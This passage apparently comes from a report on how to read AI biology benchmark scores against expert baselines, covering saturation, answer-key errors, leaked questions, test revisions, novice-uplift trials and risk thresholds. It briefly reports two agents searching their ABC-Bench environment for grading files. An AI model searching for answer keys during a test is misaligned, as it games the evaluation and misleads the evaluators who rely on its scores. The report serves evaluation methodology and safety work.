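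The top five open-weight models that Reflection compared on HPCT scored between 60% and 61%, so the group's index is almost 1. But these scores are far from 100%, and GPT-5.5 had already scored 64.7% on an earlier release of the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this pattern *stagnation*, where models' scores are close together even though there are still questions left to get right. A flat line on HPCT would therefore reflect the limits of this group of models more than a limit of the test.

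The index also depends on how it counts a test's questions. By default, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so MBCT's 200 questions count as about 14. With Reflection's scores, this gives MBCT an index of about 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Using all 200 questions gives about 0.11, which is low. Across their 60 tests, this change moved more than four in five to a different category but kept the ranking similar, so the index is better for comparing tests than for deciding when to retire one.

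An average can also hide progress on difficult tasks. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied individual tasks using item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

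Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Experts answer 40 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones correctly. An older model gets all the easy questions and 10 hard ones right, while a newer model gets all the easy ones and 20 hard ones right. Over the whole test, the ratio of model score to expert score rises from 1.4 to 1.6. On the hard questions alone, it doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. An evaluator can plot the hard questions separately, but must recalculate the expert baseline on the same questions. The evaluator also should not choose questions because one of the plotted models got them wrong, since this would make that model look worse than it is.

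### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key matter most late in a trend, when scores are close to the ceiling. Suppose experts score 60% on a test and a model scores 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, the model has covered 0.30/0.40, or 75%, of the headroom above the expert score. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, the ceiling is 92% and the model has covered 0.30/0.32, or 94%, of the headroom.

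The mistake made little difference for the model's predecessor, which scored 65%. Its share was 0.13 with a ceiling of 100% and 0.16 with a ceiling of 92%. An uncorrected answer key therefore makes recent progress look slower than it was, and the trend line will level off at 0.8 even if models become perfect.

Lowering the ceiling gives the same result as removing the faulty questions if nobody earned credit for them. Without those questions, the model's score becomes 90/92, or 97.8%, and the experts' becomes 60/92, or 65.2%. The share of headroom is again 0.94. The model-to-expert ratio is 1.5 before and after the correction, although the highest possible ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.53.

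To find mistakes in the answer key, an evaluator can look for questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Specialists should then answer these questions, mixed with a random sample of the others, without seeing the key. Checking only the questions that models got wrong could only raise their scores, because it would miss questions on which a model and the key share a mistake. After correcting the key, the evaluator needs to re-mark the older models' and the experts' answers too.

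A score above the estimated ceiling is a useful warning. If a model scores 96% on a test with an estimated ceiling of 92%, either the estimate is wrong or the model has learned some of the answer key's mistakes, perhaps because the answers were in its training data.

### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers leak into training data, models' scores rise but the expert baseline stays the same. If a model could answer 45% of the questions without memorisation but has memorised a fifth of the test, it will score about 56%. Against an expert baseline of 22%, its ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.5, even though its ability in biology has not improved.

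A good way to check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions is to write new ones and give both sets to experts and models. If the experts do equally well on both sets but a model does much worse on the new questions, the model has probably seen the old ones. If the experts and the model both do worse, the new questions are probably just harder. Without the expert scores, an evaluator couldn't tell these two cases apart.

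Keeping questions private should help prevent leaks, but the evidence is limited. Akhtar and colleagues found that public tests were no more prone to saturation than private ones. However, only 4 of their 60 tests were private, and saturation isn't a direct measure of leaks. *LABBench2* took another approach in its questions about biological databases, using obscure records that models were unlikely to know from training. A correct answer was meant to show that the model had looked up the data.

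AI agents might also find answers during a test. When Reflection reviewed attempts at the DNA fragment-design task in ABC-Bench, it found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, had searched their test environment for files related to grading. Neither found anything useful, but a successful search could have produced a sudden jump in the trend. Evaluators should read the records of the agents' attempts before treating such a jump as progress.

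### When a test changes

Test-makers revise their tests to fix mistakes, replace leaked questions or add harder ones as models improve. A revision can change scores even if the models stay the same.

VCT-V2, the second edition of VCT, came out in July 2026 with 279 questions, down from 322. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the original test, and Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of VCT-V2. A chart that put both scores under "VCT" would make the models look equally good, but they answered different questions, and only GPT-5.5 had to interpret images.

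Removing questions can alone make scores jump. Suppose a test-maker cut 43 of the 322 questions because nobody had answered them correctly. A model that scored 52% would now score 60%. The experts' score would rise by the same factor, so the ratio of model to expert score wouldn't change if the evaluator recalculated the baseline. If the evaluator kept the old baseline of about 22%, the ratio would appear to rise from 2.4 to 2.7.

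The change from LAB-Bench to its replacement, *LABBench2*, was much larger, and the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower. A model that scored 80% on an old group of tasks would therefore score between 34% and 54% on the new version. If an evaluator plotted these results as one trend and kept an old expert baseline of, say, 70%, the model would seem to fall from 1.1 times the expert score to between 0.5 and 0.8 times.

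*LABBench2* introduced written answers, document searches and sequence files at once, but its design lets readers separate the effects of some of these changes. Its questions about scientific figures come in three versions, which give the model the image, the whole paper or neither. The image version is closest to the old test, so a fall in score there mostly reflects the new questions and the written answers. Any further fall in the version with no document reflects the difficulty of finding the paper and the figure.

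Because the falls differ so much between models and tasks, subtracting a fixed number of points won't convert old scores into new ones.

### Experts who now work with AI

An expert baseline can also become outdated even if the questions don't change. Scientists tested in 2024 had mostly learned to troubleshoot experiments without AI. A group recruited today may include people who routinely ask a model for help. If the test doesn't allow AI, they might do worse because they are out of practice, or better because of what they learned from using it.

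Letting experts use AI changes what the ratio of model to expert scores measures. Suppose unaided experts score 22%, while experts with the latest model score about the same as the model. As models improve from 44% to 61%, their ratio to unaided experts rises from 2.0 to 2.8, which shows how far they have moved beyond unaided human knowledge. Their ratio to AI-assisted experts stays near 1, because the model alone does no better than a scientist who has access to it.

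Comparisons with unaided experts and with AI-assisted experts are both useful, but they belong on separate lines of a chart. The unaided baseline should keep its date and its rules on AI use, and the evaluator should update the AI-assisted baseline whenever the available models change. Replacing the unaided baseline with the AI-assisted one partway through the chart would make progress seem to stop.

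Scientific practice changes too. A protocol that was the best choice when experts wrote the test may no longer be the best, so a test-taker with up-to-date knowledge could lose marks. Evaluators should review the answer key each time a new group of experts takes the test.

### Linking two editions

The most reliable way to continue a trend after a revision is to give both editions to the same models and the same experts. This involves five steps:

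1. Choose models with a wide range of abilities whose scores are neither close to zero nor close to perfect on either edition.
2. Run them on both editions with the same settings and marking rule.
3. Have a group of experts take both editions, with half starting on the old one and half on the new one.
4. Convert all the scores to log-odds, and calculate how far each model and the expert group moved.
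5. Compare the models' average shift with the experts' shift.

The table shows an invented example. The new edition is harder for everyone, but two outcomes are possible for the experts.

| Test-taker | Old edition | New edition | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 25% | −1.10 |
| Model B | 70% | 43% | −1.13 |
| Model C | 85% | 66% | −1.07 |
| Experts, if the new edition is equally harder for them | 60% | 33% | −1.11 |
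| Experts, if it is harder mainly for models | 60% | 50% | −0.41 |

The three models' raw scores fall by 19 to 27 points, but their log-odds all fall by about 1.1. Adding 1.1 to a newer model's log-odds on the new edition therefore gives an estimate of how it would have done on the old one. For example, a score of 75% on the new edition corresponds to about 90% on the old one.

If the experts score 33% on the new edition, their log-odds have shifted as much as the models', and the evaluator can continue the line of log-odds gaps without a break. If they score 50%, model C's gap over them falls from 1.33 to 0.66, so half of its lead came from something the revision removed, such as multiple-choice options. The chart should then show a break, because the new edition measures a different advantage over experts.

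Testing the same experts on both editions gives a more precise estimate of how much their scores shift, because differences in ability between people mostly cancel out. Any remaining error in that estimate affects every comparison between editions, so the evaluator should include it in the uncertainty intervals for those comparisons. If the shift varies by type of task, as it probably would for *LABBench2*, each type needs its own link between editions.

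Older models are useful for linking editions of a benchmark, but companies eventually withdraw them. Open-weight models make good permanent reference points because anyone can keep a copy and run it again. It's best to include some that predate the old edition's publication, since they can't have learned its answers in training.

SecureBio's dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines tests using the same method as Epoch AI's index. That method could link two editions of a test through the models scored on both, but the link would cover only model scores. Unless experts had also taken both editions, the evaluator would still have to start a new trend line for the comparison with humans.

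## What a score above the expert baseline supports

GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. People cite results like this to support at least four different claims, each of which depends on an additional assumption.

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model beat these experts on these questions | Both sides took the same test under fair conditions |
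| It would beat other experts in the field on similar questions | The experts and the questions are typical of the wider groups |
| It can do the experts' work | The questions call on the abilities that the work requires, and the model is reliable enough to use |
| It makes other people more able | Those people can get good answers out of it, recognise bad ones and carry out the advice |

A model can make someone more capable even if it can't do an expert's job itself. It might fail at the whole job but explain the one step a beginner is stuck on. Conversely, it might write perfect instructions that the beginner lacks the manual skill to follow. Tests of the model working alone therefore can't show how much it helps other people.

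### Would it beat other experts?

A result may not hold for the wider field if the experts were few or poorly chosen. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some model reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. The choice of questions can also make a result misleading, even if the experts are typical of the field.

Suppose experts and a model are equally good overall on a pool of 1,000 questions but have different strengths. Half the questions ask about rare facts, and half require interpreting an image. To make the test harder, its author gives the whole pool to one expert and keeps only the 300 questions the expert gets wrong.

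| | Rare facts | Images | Whole pool | Questions a trial expert missed | Questions a trial model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 90% | 70% | 57% | 83% |
| Model | 90% | 50% | 70% | 83% | 57% |

The benchmark's author keeps the questions that the trial expert missed. Most of these are about rare facts, so the model now leads a new group of experts by 27 points. If the author instead keeps the questions that a trial model missed, the experts lead by 27 points.

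The AI Security Institute says it designed its biology and chemistry questions to be difficult, which is sensible for a test of advanced models. But readers also need to know whether the institute looked for questions that were hard for people, for models or for both.

Some newer tests are designed to be hard for models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) turned 20 real laboratory decisions into tasks and reworked any that an AI solver passed too easily. (This is not the LAB-Bench that LABBench2 replaced.) OpenAI used its own models to make the problems in GeneBench-Pro, a test of computational biology, harder. OpenAI writes in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) that it suspected this would put GPT models at a disadvantage, although other companies' models at best matched them. Low scores on tests like these may exaggerate how far models are behind people.

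The answer key can also favour the model over the specialist. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a set of 750 research tasks from OpenAI, requires each task to have either a verifiable answer or the agreement of at least 90% of domain experts. When a key rests on agreement, test-takers earn marks for giving the answer most specialists would give. A model trained on textbooks and papers is well placed to do that, while a specialist who answers from unpublished results that contradict the textbook loses the mark. The rule also removes questions on which experts disagree, where a good specialist's judgement may be worth most.

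Agreement of 90% doesn't mean that experts would score 90%. It's much easier to approve an answer than to produce it.

LabBench uses real records and marks each answer against what the laboratory actually decided. Another competent laboratory might have decided differently, so a group of experts might not score anywhere near 100%. GeneBench-Pro avoids this problem by using simulated data, so the true answer to every question is known, but the drawback is that the data aren't real.

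### Can it do experts' work?

Experts at work can ask a colleague, look through old notebooks or run a quick experiment, but on most tests they work alone. On OpenAI's written-answer version of ProtocolQA, the scientists' consensus answers scored 12 points higher than the median scientist's, which gives a rough idea of how much colleagues can add. The experts who took ABC-Bench also lost marks for programming errors, which a colleague might have caught.

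Feedback also helps models. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write scripts for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A human assistant described the setup, ran the scripts and passed back any error messages. The model consistently fixed errors at the first attempt, and sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept going until the script ran. The experts' scores in the simulated test may be too low for the same reason.

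This is direct evidence that a model can do a useful piece of laboratory programming, which a knowledge test could not provide. But the experiment was small, and a model with a true success rate of only 37% would succeed all three times about 5% of the time. The experiment also used a standard kit with the supplier's own control DNA, and no experts attempted it for comparison.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. But that figure compares the new protocol with the old one. To learn whether GPT-5 was better than experts at improving the protocol, OpenAI would have to give scientists the old protocol and the same number of attempts.

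### Tests that look more like research

Several tests from 2026 resemble ordinary research more than short questions do. About half of the tasks in LifeSciBench come with files such as images, sequences or spreadsheets, and many require a recommendation. In GeneBench-Pro, an AI agent has to analyse a messy dataset, notice what is wrong with it and reach a conclusion that would guide a later decision. In LabBench, an agent is given a laboratory's records and has to say what to do next.

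OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, includes scores for the first two tests in the table.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, 750 tasks | 60.3% | No measured expert score |
| GeneBench-Pro, 129 problems | 37.1% | No measured expert score; reviewers estimate 20–40 hours of expert time per problem |
| LabBench, 20 decisions | 40.8% | The laboratory's own decision serves as the answer key |

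Liu, Ho and colleagues report LifeSciBench scores only for AI models, so nobody can calculate an expert-normalised score. Experts did write and review the tasks. The 173 task-writers all had doctorates and industry experience, and another 453 reviewers agreed in 98.3% of cases that the tasks reflected real life-science work.

GeneBench-Pro's time estimate can't substitute for an expert baseline score, because it gives how long an expert would need but not how often the expert would be right. If experts given 30 hours solved half of the problems, GPT-6 Astra's score would be 0.74 times theirs, and if they solved 90%, it would be 0.41 times theirs.

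OpenAI reported a GeneBench-Pro score of 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode, but lists it at 32.3% in the GPT-6 Astra announcement. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 37.1% with the 28.7% from June would suggest an improvement of 8.4 points, while the two scores in the announcement differ by 4.8. In June, OpenAI thought models might saturate the test by the end of the year, but 37.1% is still far from saturation.

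A model's score on LifeSciBench depends heavily on whether partial credit counts. A response passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-Rosalind averaged 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. OpenAI reports a score of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't say which measure it used. The model's lead over GPT-Rosalind is 2.7 percentage points if the score is the average share of points, but 24.2 if it is the pass rate.

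A model that is often wrong can save experts time, but only if they can check its answers quickly. Suppose a GeneBench-Pro problem takes an expert 30 hours and a model solves 37% of such problems. If checking an answer takes 5 hours, and the expert redoes the work whenever the answer is wrong, the expert spends an average of 5 + 0.63 × 30, or about 24 hours, per problem. If checking takes 15 hours, the average rises to about 34 hours, which is longer than working without the model. OpenAI considers current agents too unreliable to replace experts, but it expects even partial automation to be valuable because a model's attempt costs only a few dollars.

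The kind of mistake a model makes also matters. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Given a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so a test of knowledge would miss this weakness. The effect of the hint also suggests that a specialist who can supply one may get much more out of a model than a beginner who can't.

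BioBasicsBench covers more routine work. OpenAI and Ligo, an enzyme design company, made its 100 tasks from real gels, colony plates, microscope images and instrument readings, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). OpenAI argues that older tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday results because they use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. A model that beats experts at reading published figures may therefore still struggle with unpublished results from failed experiments. To compare the model with experts on this work, an evaluator would need to show biologists the same raw results.

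### Does it make other people more able?

The AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is large even at the lower end.

But 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying these by 4.7 gives the AI group a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high.

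A feasibility rating also applies only to the written protocol. The Institute scores AI-written protocols on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. It then tested selected protocols in a laboratory. These tests support the scale, but they don't show that the people in the study could have followed their own protocols.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and the people who assessed the results didn't know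 who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect on completion precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a model to all five tasks together, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

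There were other signs of a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its odds of success were 1.8 times as high, although its success rate was only 1.25 times as high. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but these aren't 22 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

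A researcher who worked on the trial recalls in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their high scores on biology tests, and used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. So neither a poor choice of models nor those filters can explain the weak result.

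The chat records suggest some better explanations. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI group came to think that AI had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

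These results are for models from mid-2025. On VCT, o3 scored 17 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer agents can do much more by themselves, so a repeat of the trial might give different results. The participants were also mostly undergraduates, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help someone who already has good laboratory skills.

Even a large benefit to novices shouldn't be read as a proportional increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

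### Early warning or overstatement?

Some people treat a score above the expert baseline as an early warning worth acting on. A person who wants to misuse biology needs knowledge, and tests can show that a model has it long before anyone can organise a laboratory trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks of laboratory work, and leading models had advanced by the time the results came out. If a company waits for proof that novices can succeed, it may have to add safeguards to a model that is already in use. For an open-weight model, it may be too late to add them, since release is often irreversible, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

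Others think that such scores overstate practical ability. Their best evidence is the trial, but they can also point to LAB-Bench. According to *LABBench2*, models came close to perfect scores or exceeded human scores on some parts of that benchmark. They then did far worse on its more realistic successor. On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those that came with files or links.

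Each view is right about a different claim. A warning is useful even if the danger is unlikely, provided that acting on it is a small burden compared with the harm that ignoring it could cause. A company can reasonably tighten its filters or pay for a laboratory study because a model beat the experts on VCT, but it can't use that score to claim that the model does a virologist's job or turns a novice into a virologist. Those claims need results like the ones from the robot experiment and the trial, and so far these are few, small or old.

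### Expert baselines as risk thresholds

AI companies build this kind of reasoning into their safety rules by defining capability levels in advance and adding safeguards when a model reaches one. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it kept its existing safeguards after judging that the new models had not reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest threshold, "Critical", in cybersecurity, and OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse.

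These thresholds describe what a model could enable someone to do. No single test measures that, so companies use test results as indicators. The expert score on TroubleshootingBench was one indicator for biology. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. This suits a risk decision because a determined person could use the same setting, even if it gives the model more generous conditions than the experts had.

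An expert baseline can help to rule a dangerous capability in or out, but the same baseline is rarely good for both. Suppose almost all models that would give novices substantial help pass a modest baseline, such as the median expert's score, but many other models pass it too. Fewer models of either kind would pass a demanding baseline, such as the best expert's score.

| | Modest baseline | Demanding baseline |
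|---|---|---|
| Share of the helpful models that pass | 95% | 70% |
| Share of the other models that pass | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a model is helpful if it passes | 28% | 64% |
| Chance that a model is helpful if it fails | 3% | 8% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Failing the modest baseline is reassuring, but passing it raises the chance that a model has a real capability only from 20% to 28%. Passing the demanding baseline is much stronger evidence. A company could use the modest baseline to decide which models need further testing and the demanding one to decide which need stronger safeguards straight away.

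If the baseline is very low, nearly every model passes the threshold. Every model in Reflection's comparison beat the experts on HPCT, so a rule based on that score can't distinguish a new model from last year's. Staff may also start to ignore a threshold that every model passes. The company then needs another threshold, preferably one based on realistic tasks or a laboratory study.

An uncertain baseline makes the threshold uncertain. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench threshold, for example, was roughly the score of the third-best of 12 experts. If those 12 were a random sample of similar scientists, the third-best could rank anywhere from about the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the wider group (a 95% interval). A threshold meant to represent a strong specialist might therefore represent an average one.

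If weak or poorly paid experts make the baseline too low, companies introduce safeguards too early, which may block legitimate biologists' questions. If some experts secretly used AI, the baseline may be too high, and companies introduce safeguards too late. One solution is to use different ends of the baseline's uncertainty range for different decisions. On ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, where experts averaged 0.33 ± 0.12, a cautious company could start further tests when a model reaches 0.21, and wait until it scores well above 0.45 before announcing that it outperforms experts.

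McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would disprove their conclusions, and whether they committed to these conditions beforehand. For an expert baseline, this means publishing the raw score that will trigger action before testing the model. Otherwise, a company could recruit a stronger group of experts after seeing its model's result. If this raised the baseline from 20% to 30%, a model that scored 25% would drop below the threshold even though the model hadn't changed.
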